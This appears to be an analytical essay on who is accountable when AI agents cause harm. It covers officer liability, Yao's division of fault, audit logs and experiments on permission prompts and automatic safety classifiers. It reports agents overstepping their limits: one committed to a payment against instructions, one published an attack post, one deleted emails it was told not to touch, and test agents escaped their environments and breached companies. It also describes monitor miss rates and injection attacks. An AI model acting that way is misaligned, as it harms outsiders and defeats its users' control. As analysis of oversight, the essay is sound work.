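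The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains that Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, a sister company that built and ran the platform with help from other suppliers. Two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the other suppliers had attached caveats to their own assurances, parts of which were statements of good intention or expectation, not reports of completed work.

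Abarca told TSB's decision-makers that they could rely on the letter. He did not check whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' statements, and the board's papers did not include the letter. The regulator accepted that he had helped to postpone the move the year before, when TSB wasn't ready, and that he had never intended to go ahead too early. But it found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. It fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled.

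A company that buys an agent can easily end up in the same position. The provider, relying on assurances from the company that made the model, writes that the agent is secure, and an officer passes this on to the board. After the TSB case, a British bank's technology chief could hardly argue that such a letter was enough. The officer would learn more by asking which tests the provider ran, on which version, and whether the agent had the same permissions in the tests as it will have at the bank.

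Abarca's case concerned his own conduct. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that it was still unclear whether a senior manager could also be liable for failings by the people below them. That question matters for an officer when a configurer disregards a sensible policy. Enforcement was also slow, with the fine coming five years after the outage.

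### Do officers understand what they sign?

A sceptic could point to the American chief executive who signed a certificate about a rule he did not know. Directors already read hundreds of pages before a meeting, and few have ever configured an agent, so a new duty may only give them another document to read.

Supporters can reply that directors can question how an agent is controlled without knowing how a neural network works, just as they can ask about a missing €2 million without being accountants. They can ask how much the agent could pay out in a day, who can raise that amount, and when someone last tried to make the agent fail. Abarca's fault was not technical either, since anyone who read the supplier's letter carefully could have seen that some tests were unfinished.

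This reply works well for permission scope, which people can describe in plain numbers, but less well for the agent's own judgement. A director who hears that an agent "matches 99.5% of invoices correctly" may not realise, even after two days of training, that the tests contained no fraudulent invoices.

### Who ends up with the blame

Accountability meant for top executives can end up falling on the person in charge of technology or security. At TSB, the chief information officer received the personal fine. In 2023, the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security over what they had told investors about its cyber defences. It did not sue the chief executive. A judge dismissed most of the case, and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025, but by then the head of security had spent two years defending himself.

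NIS2 and DORA make this harder by placing the main duties on the management body as a whole. DORA also requires that body to set the budget, so directors cannot easily blame a security chief for lacking staff they refused to pay for. But DORA also lets authorities penalise other responsible individuals, who could include the security chief. It would help if companies recorded requests for money and the answers to them, so that a security chief could prove that the board had turned down a request to audit the agent's logins.

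Sometimes the security chief deserves the blame. Abarca had real authority, a written list of responsibilities and the chance to ask more questions. A fair rule would consider what each officer could have changed, including officers whose jobs are not in technology.

### When the insurer pays

Companies commonly buy insurance that covers their directors' legal costs and any compensation the directors owe. If the insurer pays for the €400,000 theft, the managing director may lose little money. German law tries to prevent this for management board members of stock corporations. If the company insures them, they must bear at least 10% of the damage themselves, up to a cap of at least one and a half times their fixed annual salary. But they can buy separate insurance for that share, and the requirement does not apply to the managing directors of a GmbH.

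Insurance can't lift a temporary ban on an officer or remove their name from a published decision, and British financial regulators forbid firms to arrange insurance against the regulators' fines. Insurers may also ask about a company's AI agents before they agree to cover its directors, though they may not know enough to ask good questions.

Fines on individual officers are often small. TSB paid £48.65 million, according to Scottish Financial News' *Former TSB CIO fined £81,620 for mismanagement of IT migration*, about 600 times as much as Abarca. The damage to an officer's career probably matters more to them than the fine.

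Officers who fear being held accountable could also make matters worse for the clerk. The easiest way for a board to look careful is to require a person to approve every payment the agent makes, because this produces a long record of human oversight. A regulator could discourage this by asking the board for evidence that anyone could check so many payments. But even a diligent board cannot redesign the approval screen, and can only ask the provider for changes or buy a different agent.

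## The case for dividing accountability by control

Supporters of a fifth position argue that each person or company should answer only for the part of the timber payment it controlled, because nobody controlled all of it. They add that the records should show who controlled each part.

Each party's share of the blame would depend on the facts. A clerk who ignored a red warning about the new account number would deserve most of it. If the agent had the old account number on file but the screen didn't show it, much of the blame would shift to the provider. If the officers had refused to pay for a second reviewer, some of the blame would shift to them.

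If accountability were divided by control, nobody could blame the agent itself. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the researcher Kate Crawford uses the term "accountability laundering" for companies blaming the algorithm. She wants an audit of the whole chain to find out what went wrong and who was responsible. California's AB 316 already rules out that excuse in court, but it does not specify how to divide liability.

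### How Yao would divide liability

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, develops this position in detail for American law. Courts already divide responsibility among people who carry out a plan together, such as clients, contractors, employees and consultants. Yao wants them to compare a person's work with an agent to these relationships. The idea draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when they share a goal, fit their plans to each other's and respond to each other as they go. Yao thinks that agents only imitate this, but that users trust them as if they were real partners. Harm occurs when the agent carries out a different plan from the one the user thinks it is following.

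The framework distinguishes pure tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift. In pure tool use, the person controls every step, as with a calculator, and the ordinary law on defective products and missing warnings applies.

In joint planning, the person usually sets the goal and the agent works out the steps. Yao compares this agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a roofer is generally not liable for the roofer's careless methods, whereas an employer who directs how staff work is generally liable for their carelessness. So a user who set a harmless goal would not automatically be liable for a harmful method the agent chose. Liability would move to the provider or deployer that left the agent free to use that method.

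Sometimes the agent makes the plan and the person carries it out, as when the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would then apply the rules for professionals who rely on a consultant. The professionals must question the advice, but the AI provider may be liable for negligent misrepresentation if its product presented guesses as established facts.

In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the user's goal with another without checking. Yao's example, based on lawsuits against Character.AI, is a companion chatbot that gradually moves towards encouraging self-harm although nobody asked it to. An employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own, which lawyers call a frolic. By the same reasoning, Yao would free the user from liability and make the provider strictly liable for a design that could drift this far unchecked.

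A court would tell these situations apart by examining the harmful step in the log. It would ask whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals or tool calls led from that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within the agent's permissions. It would also ask whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by doing something irreversible or affecting an outsider. Steps in the same incident can fall into different situations.

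Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for providers. Their agents would have to:

- describe any high-risk action and get a person's confirmation before taking it;
- show sources and uncertainty when they give advice that people may rely on;
- check from time to time that their work still matches the user's goal;
- keep logs that reveal any tampering.

A judge can check whether an agent has these features without understanding its neural network. Coding agents already ask permission before taking technical risks such as running a command. Yao wants them to ask at legal boundaries too, such as before making a large payment or a factual claim about a named person. Users could relax these checks by switching to an autonomous mode, and they could bear more of the fault if their choice was informed. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a provider whose agent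 invented accusations against somebody.

The comparisons with human workers are limited because a victim can sue a careless roofer or an employee acting outside the job, but not an AI agent. Yao therefore has to shift the liability to a company, and contractor law alone does not explain why that company should be the provider. The better reason is that the provider could have built a limit into the agent.

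The contractor rule could also reward inattention. A user who types "just sort it out" controls less of the agent's method than one who writes careful instructions, so looks less liable. Yao partly deals with this by treating a user as negligent if they knowingly give an agent blanket authority. Courts would do better to consider the control each party could reasonably have used, whether or not they used it.

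### Three agents that went too far

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco startup, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it messaged people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), the agent agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he spent nearly €4,000 just to attend.

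Heyneman configured the agent, was the only person who could have approved its actions and, as founder, was also the officer. He could have required the agent to ask before it sent anything, but he received no request about the sponsorship. The provider controlled which settings he had and which were on by default. Andrew Lee, who runs the company behind the agent, advises people to let an agent draft emails but to check them before they are sent. He also told CBS News, in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. That may be true, but a provider that knows users write muddled prompts can make its agent stop before it accepts a price.

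Yao classes the sponsorship as joint planning, even if Heyneman hadn't authorised it, because paying for a sponsorship is a way of getting to Davos. The provider or deployer may be liable if there was no spending cap or confirmation step to prevent the purchase. Heyneman would bear part of the fault if he had knowingly let the agent make contracts. How fault is divided would depend on his exact instructions and settings, which the news reports do not give.

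In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how an agent he had never agreed to use attacked him in a blog post of about 1,100 words in February 2026. He had rejected code that the agent submitted to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts that he helps maintain. At first he could not find out who was running the agent.

The owner later came forward anonymously. They had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When it reported other people's comments, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not read the post before it went online, and they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

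The owner configured the agent and could have approved each action, but chose not to. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected their personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish whatever it wrote. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can download and change, and the owner switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did. Most of the accountability seems to belong to the owner, with some for the software's developers if they made it easy to publish without review. There is no officer to hold accountable, since the owner described the agent as a personal experiment.

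The agent's file of plain-English instructions included the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit the file, and the owner did not know when that line had appeared. If the owner wrote it, they set up an agent that was likely to pick fights. If the agent added it, the case is closer to drift, though the owner still left the agent unsupervised. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. A dated history of the file and of the owner's messages could have settled much of this, but the public record covers only what the agent did on the code-sharing site GitHub.

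The third user was Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta. She asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), although The Star puts the number in the thousands. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

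Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that an agent that had behaved well for weeks in a test inbox lost its user's original instruction in her real inbox, which was much larger. An agent's working memory is limited, so it condenses the older parts of a long session and can lose an instruction when it does. A proper permission prompt doesn't have this weakness, because software outside the model blocks the action until someone answers.

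Yue was not accountable as an approver, since the agent never asked for her approval. As the configurer, she could have given it read-only access, which is enough to suggest deletions. She called the episode a "rookie mistake". But if a safety director at Meta can mistake a typed request for a reliable control, the developers of such software should expect other users to do the same. They also controlled whether she had a stop button on her phone. No officer seems to have been involved in her experiment.

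### When nobody could have approved

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called his company's case "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Anthropic found that its models had breached three companies, according to The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*.

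No one approved the actions through which these agents caused harm, and the victims had no say in how the tests ran. Each developer was the provider, deployer and configurer. It chose the goal, the tools and the barriers, and its officers controlled the containment budget. Dividing accountability by control therefore assigns nearly all of it to the developer. An engineer who left a gap in a barrier might have to answer to the company, but that should not reduce what the company owes to outsiders.

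The law is less clear, because computer-misuse laws assume a human intruder who acts with intent, and courts have not decided whether negligence or product liability covers such cases, according to The Next Web. Regulators can act before a court settles who compensates the victims. In early December, the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the cases as the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules.

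### What the audit log has to hold

A list of completed payments cannot show who controlled what. For the timber invoice, the log would need at least five kinds of entry:

| Entry | In the timber case | What it helps to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Instruction** | The finance department's request to pay invoices that match an order, with its date and author | Whether the payment was part of the agent's task |
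| **Permissions in force** | Payments of up to €50,000 to any account, with one approval | What the configurer had made possible |
| **Policy version** | The standing rules as they stood that day, who last changed them and who signed them off | Whether the configurer followed the officers' policy, and whether the policy was sensible |
| **What the approver was shown** | An exact copy of the clerk's screen, without the bank account | Whether a careful clerk could have noticed the fraud |
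| **Tool calls** | The search that found the supplier's old account number, and the command that paid the new one | Whether the agent had the information that the screen left out |

The tool calls could completely change how accountability is divided. If the search returned the old account number, the provider's software had both numbers and never compared them. If the furniture maker never entered the old number, the provider could say it had nothing to compare.

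Recording how long the clerk looked at the request and how many others were waiting also helps a court tell carelessness from overwork. But this means monitoring the clerk closely, so the employer should limit who can see the record and what they may use it for.

The EU's AI Act requires less than this. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and must let providers and deployers monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and deployers have the same duty. The Act lists log entries in detail only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each match. These duties, like the Act's rules on human oversight, do not apply yet and probably won't cover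 the invoice agent.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Under the EU's product liability rules, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them before the person sues.

The party that keeps the logs often has the most to lose from what they show. Yao would let courts assume the facts least favorable to a company when its logs are missing, selective or altered, much as courts presume a defect under the EU's disclosure rule when a provider withholds evidence. This would give companies a reason to keep good records, but it cannot work against an anonymous owner whom nobody can find.

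### Chains of agents from several companies

Tracing gets much harder when one agent passes work to another. Suppose a landlord tells a property management agent to save energy in an empty flat but keep it above 10°C. The agent passes the job to a second company's scheduling agent, which tells a third company's heating agent that the flat is empty and the heating can go off. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does €12,000 of damage to the downstairs neighbour's home.

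The property company's log shows that its agent passed on the right instruction, and the heating company's log shows that its agent followed a valid one. Only a record of both handoffs would show that the scheduling agent left out the temperature limit. The landlord may not know that the scheduling agent exists.

Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that the law is still written for one agent with an identifiable developer and a person who authorised it to act. Product liability rules for components depend on somebody having chosen the parts beforehand, but here the first agent chose the second while it was working. Srinivasan would require a record of every handoff showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because even a perfect record of an unknown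 agent's actions wouldn't identify anyone to hold accountable.

Whether anyone can insist on such records depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can log every handoff. If several organisations share a platform, they can agree on common rules. The open internet has no central authority, and failures between agents can fall outside any single organisation's controls.

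Better analysis can make up for some of this. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts draw a graph of how people, companies and AI systems influenced each other, and use it to divide fault among developers, deployers and users. Courts would also treat an agent's safety features as evidence of how much care the people behind it had taken. This approach could help a judge organise a complicated case, but a missing handoff record would still leave a gap in the graph.

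Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a rule that needs less tracing. Under this rule, whoever accepts a service is responsible for what they do with it, because they could have refused it. The company that builds a model into an agent is responsible for acting on the model's output, the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user is responsible for using the whole chain. In the burst pipe case, the heating company would be responsible for accepting an order to switch off the heating in freezing weather, and the landlord for using these agents at all. Victims would know where to start, but the rule is too lenient on the scheduling company, which made the worst mistake, and a landlord has little chance of inspecting agents chosen by another agent.

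### Approvals for the actions that matter most

Dividing accountability doesn't require a person to approve every action. Singapore launched IMDA's framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. It advises organisations to require human approval at defined checkpoints, especially for high-stakes or irreversible actions such as making payments or permanently deleting data, and to check regularly that this oversight works. The framework doesn't specify who pays after a loss.

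More than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced the Singapore Consensus after a conference in May 2026. It lists human oversight as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The others include giving an agent only the access it needs, making its identity traceable, keeping its actions auditable and being able to interrupt it. The Consensus finds that responsibility for this work is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open source projects, and that no single actor can make agents safe. This supports dividing the work of prevention, but it doesn't mean that a court should divide compensation in the same way.

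If approvers answered only for those few important actions, the configurer and the officers would answer for everything that the rules allowed without asking.

### Who pays the victim

The most practical objection to dividing accountability is that it makes compensation difficult and expensive for victims to pursue. The neighbour with the flooded home would have to find three software companies, obtain their logs and prove how much each one contributed to the damage. Expert fees could exceed the €12,000 claim. Each company could also blame the other two until the neighbour gave up.

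Joint and several liability largely answers this. When several parties are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then recover the others' shares. The EU's product liability rules work this way, and EU data protection law has a similar rule for organisations responsible for the same unlawful processing of personal data.

Suppose a court puts 50% of the fault on the scheduling company, 30% on the heating company and 20% on the property company, which let its agent hire others without any checks. The scheduling company is bankrupt, so if each company owed only its own share, the neighbour would get €6,000. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour gets the full €12,000 from the two solvent companies. If they split the missing half in proportion to their fault, the heating company pays €7,200 in total and the property company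 €4,800.

The companies still need the logs to work out how much each owes, but they can argue about that after the neighbour's ceiling has been repaired. They also have a reason to work only with companies that keep good records and can pay their debts.

The property company could fairly complain that it pays twice its share because someone else went bankrupt. Lawmakers must choose whether that loss falls on a company that was partly at fault or on a blameless victim. California compromises by applying joint and several liability to economic losses such as repair bills, while each defendant pays only its own share for harm such as pain and suffering. For chains of agents, Srinivasan also mentions dividing the damages by fault, or presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

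This kind of liability should apply only to the companies. If it extended to approvers, a clerk who was 5% at fault could have to pay for the whole loss. It also helps victims only if they can prove that at least one party is liable. If nobody can trace an agent's owner, and its developer gave the software away for free, there may be nobody to compensate the victim.

### Where the five positions part

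Under all five positions, somebody should check the timber supplier's new bank account. They differ on who needs a stronger incentive to make sure that happens, and much of the disagreement is about facts. Holding the clerk accountable makes sense only if people who answer permission prompts stop enough harmful actions. If they approve most of the harmful actions, the people who set permissions in advance matter more.

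Each rule also gives different people a reason to spend money on safety. Product liability motivates the provider, safety cases mostly the deployer, and personal duties the officers. Dividing accountability motivates everyone, but less strongly. Any of these rules might produce better agents, or just better paperwork with the approval screen unchanged, depending on whether accountability changes how companies design their products.

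## Whether approvals or preset permissions stop more harm

Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people refuse a bad action when an agent asks for permission. People refused about one in seven dangerous commands in one experiment and three in five unwanted actions in the other. Both experiments also tested automatic checks as an alternative to asking about everything, and one tested rules that users wrote themselves.

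### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic ran the larger experiment before it made an automatic check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a special test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

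Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's classifier, the model that checks actions in a person's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using these testers as a second check would have caught about one in twenty of its misses.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed the same. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six. They may not have read or understood the commands, or they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They did not know that anyone was judging their approvals, so the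 experiment does not test the kind of accountability that reduced errors among the students in Skitka and colleagues' study.

Catch rates alone favour an overcautious check, since software that blocked every action would catch 100% of the harmful ones. Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for this experiment. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own employees' sessions.

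Anthropic sells Claude Code, including the classifier, and a product that interrupts people less is easier to sell. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic has meanwhile made the classifier mode the default on every plan in newer versions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

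Two outside firms have tested the check at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the check, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. OpenAI's automatic reviewer made a clearer difference, cutting successful attacks on one of the company's models from 19% to about 6%.

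The classifier did much worse on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its April version with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but not how far the agent could go to achieve it. The system let through 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions were of a kind the classifier was designed not to review. Among those it did review, it missed 70% of the bad ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

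Ji and colleagues say their results do not contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. Recognizing a clearly dangerous command is easier than judging whether an ambiguous action is what the user meant. Nobody tested human approvers on the harder task, so its results do not show that people would do better.

### What people do with real prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This figure alone does not prove that they are careless, because a perfect approver would still approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

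The more telling comparison is with Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, which users reject 39% of the time. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they evidently read them. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers also set limits beforehand, watched agents work and reviewed the results. Someone who clicks through permission prompts may therefore still supervise the agent in other ways.

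Checking the finished code does not replace careful approval, because reading a password file or deleting a backup may leave no trace in it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

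Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey cannot establish why, but the result gives employers little reason to expect that a presentation about past incidents will make approvers more careful.

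People try to save their attention for risky requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 77% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Just under half said they read permission prompts carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they suggest. Saving attention for risky requests also works only if the prompt makes the risk clear.

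Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions in which people approved actions themselves and 2.4% of flagged sessions with the automatic check.

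These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each caused serious harm. If the safety system flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Users also chose which mode to work in. If they kept manual approval for delicate work on live systems, as Anthropic advises, those sessions would contain more serious harm however well people checked.

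### Seven things nobody asked for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 US residents who do not work in software supervise an assistant in an online simulation. The assistant sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and wrapped up their travel plans. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were necessary and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

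Each participant used one of three designs. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the remaining ten to the participant. The last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

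| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Approve every action** | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| **Model allows or asks** | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| **User's own rules** | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, users' own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for each action, with a margin of error of about 12 points. They also blocked less than the model's design, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

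The rules did badly because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), so 199 of the 245 overreach actions came back to them as permission prompts. They approved 133 of these, or two thirds. The "never" rules blocked 31 more actions, and the "allow" rules let 15 run.

Private information is the clearest example. None of the necessary actions involved it, so "never" would have blocked all the overreach in that category without blocking anything necessary. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They could not know what would come up, so keeping the decision open must have seemed prudent. But in a questionnaire before the task, participants had answered "never" to examples that matched 56 of the overreach actions they later saw as prompts. A few minutes after ruling those examples out, they approved 24 of the 56 actions.

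The model's result also reflects the participants' decisions more than the software's performance. The model flagged all seven overreach actions and referred them to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Blocking the actions instead would have stopped all seven, but it would also have stopped three necessary actions that the model could not classify with confidence, including the $35 ride to the airport. Claude Code's classifier normally blocks such actions itself, which is a large part of why the two automatic checks performed so differently.

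Yan's comparison has several weaknesses. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule writers later, for that group alone, although the gap was just as large without them. The four categories were coarse, so a participant who wanted the airport ride but not the lounge pass could not sensibly answer "never" to spending money. No real money or messages were at stake. The designs also differed in several ways, so the study cannot show whether writing the rules or some other difference made people more lenient.

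The two-thirds approval rate may partly reflect who saw the prompts. Participants who felt most strongly about a category may have chosen "never", leaving the remaining prompts to more relaxed people. This cannot explain why the rules blocked less overreach overall, because the overall figure includes everything that "never" blocked. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that any request still reaching them was reasonable. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to whether a design works.

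### Why one group caught so much more

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants who saw every action refused 59.6% of the actions that overreached. The two experiments differed in at least five ways.

The wording of approval prompts probably matters a lot. Yan's participants read sentences such as "Read your private messages", whereas Anthropic's testers saw commands. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most permission prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the approver less information than a preview of the changes or a plan would.

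Sometimes a command's text doesn't show whether running it will do damage. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automatic approvers on pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command, where only one task in each pair would do damage. Approvers that judged the text blocked both the dangerous and the harmless versions. Those that used the command's observed effects let less harm through and blocked fewer harmless actions. A person who sees only the text has the same problem as the approvers that judged the text.

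Bad actions were also much more common in Yan's study, where they made up seven in eighteen, so participants soon had a reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad command in a whole session, so they had good reason to expect the next prompt to be harmless. Session length also matters, but it doesn't fully explain the difference. Yan's participants spent about two minutes on their decisions, while some testers answered more than 50 prompts, but even early in a session, testers caught only 17% of bad commands.

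Yan also told participants that their task was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant, whereas the testers were there to write software and permission prompts interrupted that work. Most real approvers are more like the testers. The testers probably knew more about software than Yan's participants, but that knowledge did not protect them.

Finally, a "catch" did not always mean the same thing. Approving a clearly dangerous command is a mistake, but approving a lounge pass they had not asked for may not be, since the person might be glad to have it. In Yan's first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight. Excluding that fairly harmless action raises the group's refusal rate to about 68%.

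Neither figure applies directly to the accounts clerk. The clerk reads plain language, as Yan's participants did, but fraudulent invoices are rare, the queue is long, and the screen doesn't show the bank account. The furniture maker would learn more about its own clerk from the monthly fake invoices than from either experiment.

### Attention as a limited budget

Approval fatigue means that every harmless prompt uses attention that a dangerous one may need later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. An approver catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of prompts, called the capacity, and then becomes less reliable with each further prompt. The chance of catching a dangerous action at prompt number *n* is

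*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the capacity. With a capacity of 25, the approver is perfect for the first 25 prompts, catches half of the dangerous actions by prompt 50, and catches only 20% from prompt 65 onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, two thirds of which needed approval or should not have run at all. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the approver. Dangerous actions run without review if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, the approver is worn out by the time dangerous actions arrive. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the approver and let 42% of all dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. Doubling the capacity reduced the share let through to 22% under the best policy and 39% when every action was sent.

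This result comes from a simulation and follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed. Anthropic's data support a decline in reliability, but not a starting point of 100%. Even the worst approver in Turan's model catches 20% of dangerous actions, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught when they were fresh. The simulation also included an unusually high share of dangerous actions. In ordinary work, most prompts are harmless, so asking about everything would waste even more attention.

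*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several policies, also with assumed fatigue, and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. Suppose ten of 100 actions are harmful. An approver who sees all 100 and catches a fifth of the harmful ones stops two. An approver who sees only 20 might catch four fifths of the harmful ones among them. If the filter that selects those 20 includes eight harmful actions, the approver stops about six, but if it includes only two, the approver stops one or two, which is no better than reviewing all 100.

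Even with a good filter, somebody has to decide what counts as risky, and people may disagree. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately about the 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. A real finance director and sales manager could easily differ as much about which payments need a second look. The approver should not have to decide what counts as risky each time a prompt appears.

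Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage outlasts a single session. People who let an agent do the work get less practice at it, so they gradually lose the skill they need to judge the agent. The paper draws on decades of automation research, but it is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns chatbots and older systems. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important moments and to help users regain an overview of what the agent is doing. They want deployers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them maintain their professional skills.

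### When preset permissions fail

People often make poor decisions when they set permissions in advance, too. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (text commands that control a computer) to run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off altogether.

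These users were configuring their own agents, often because prompts kept interrupting them. Approval fatigue can therefore lead users to set bad standing rules. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" when tired won't see later prompts that they might have read when more alert. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

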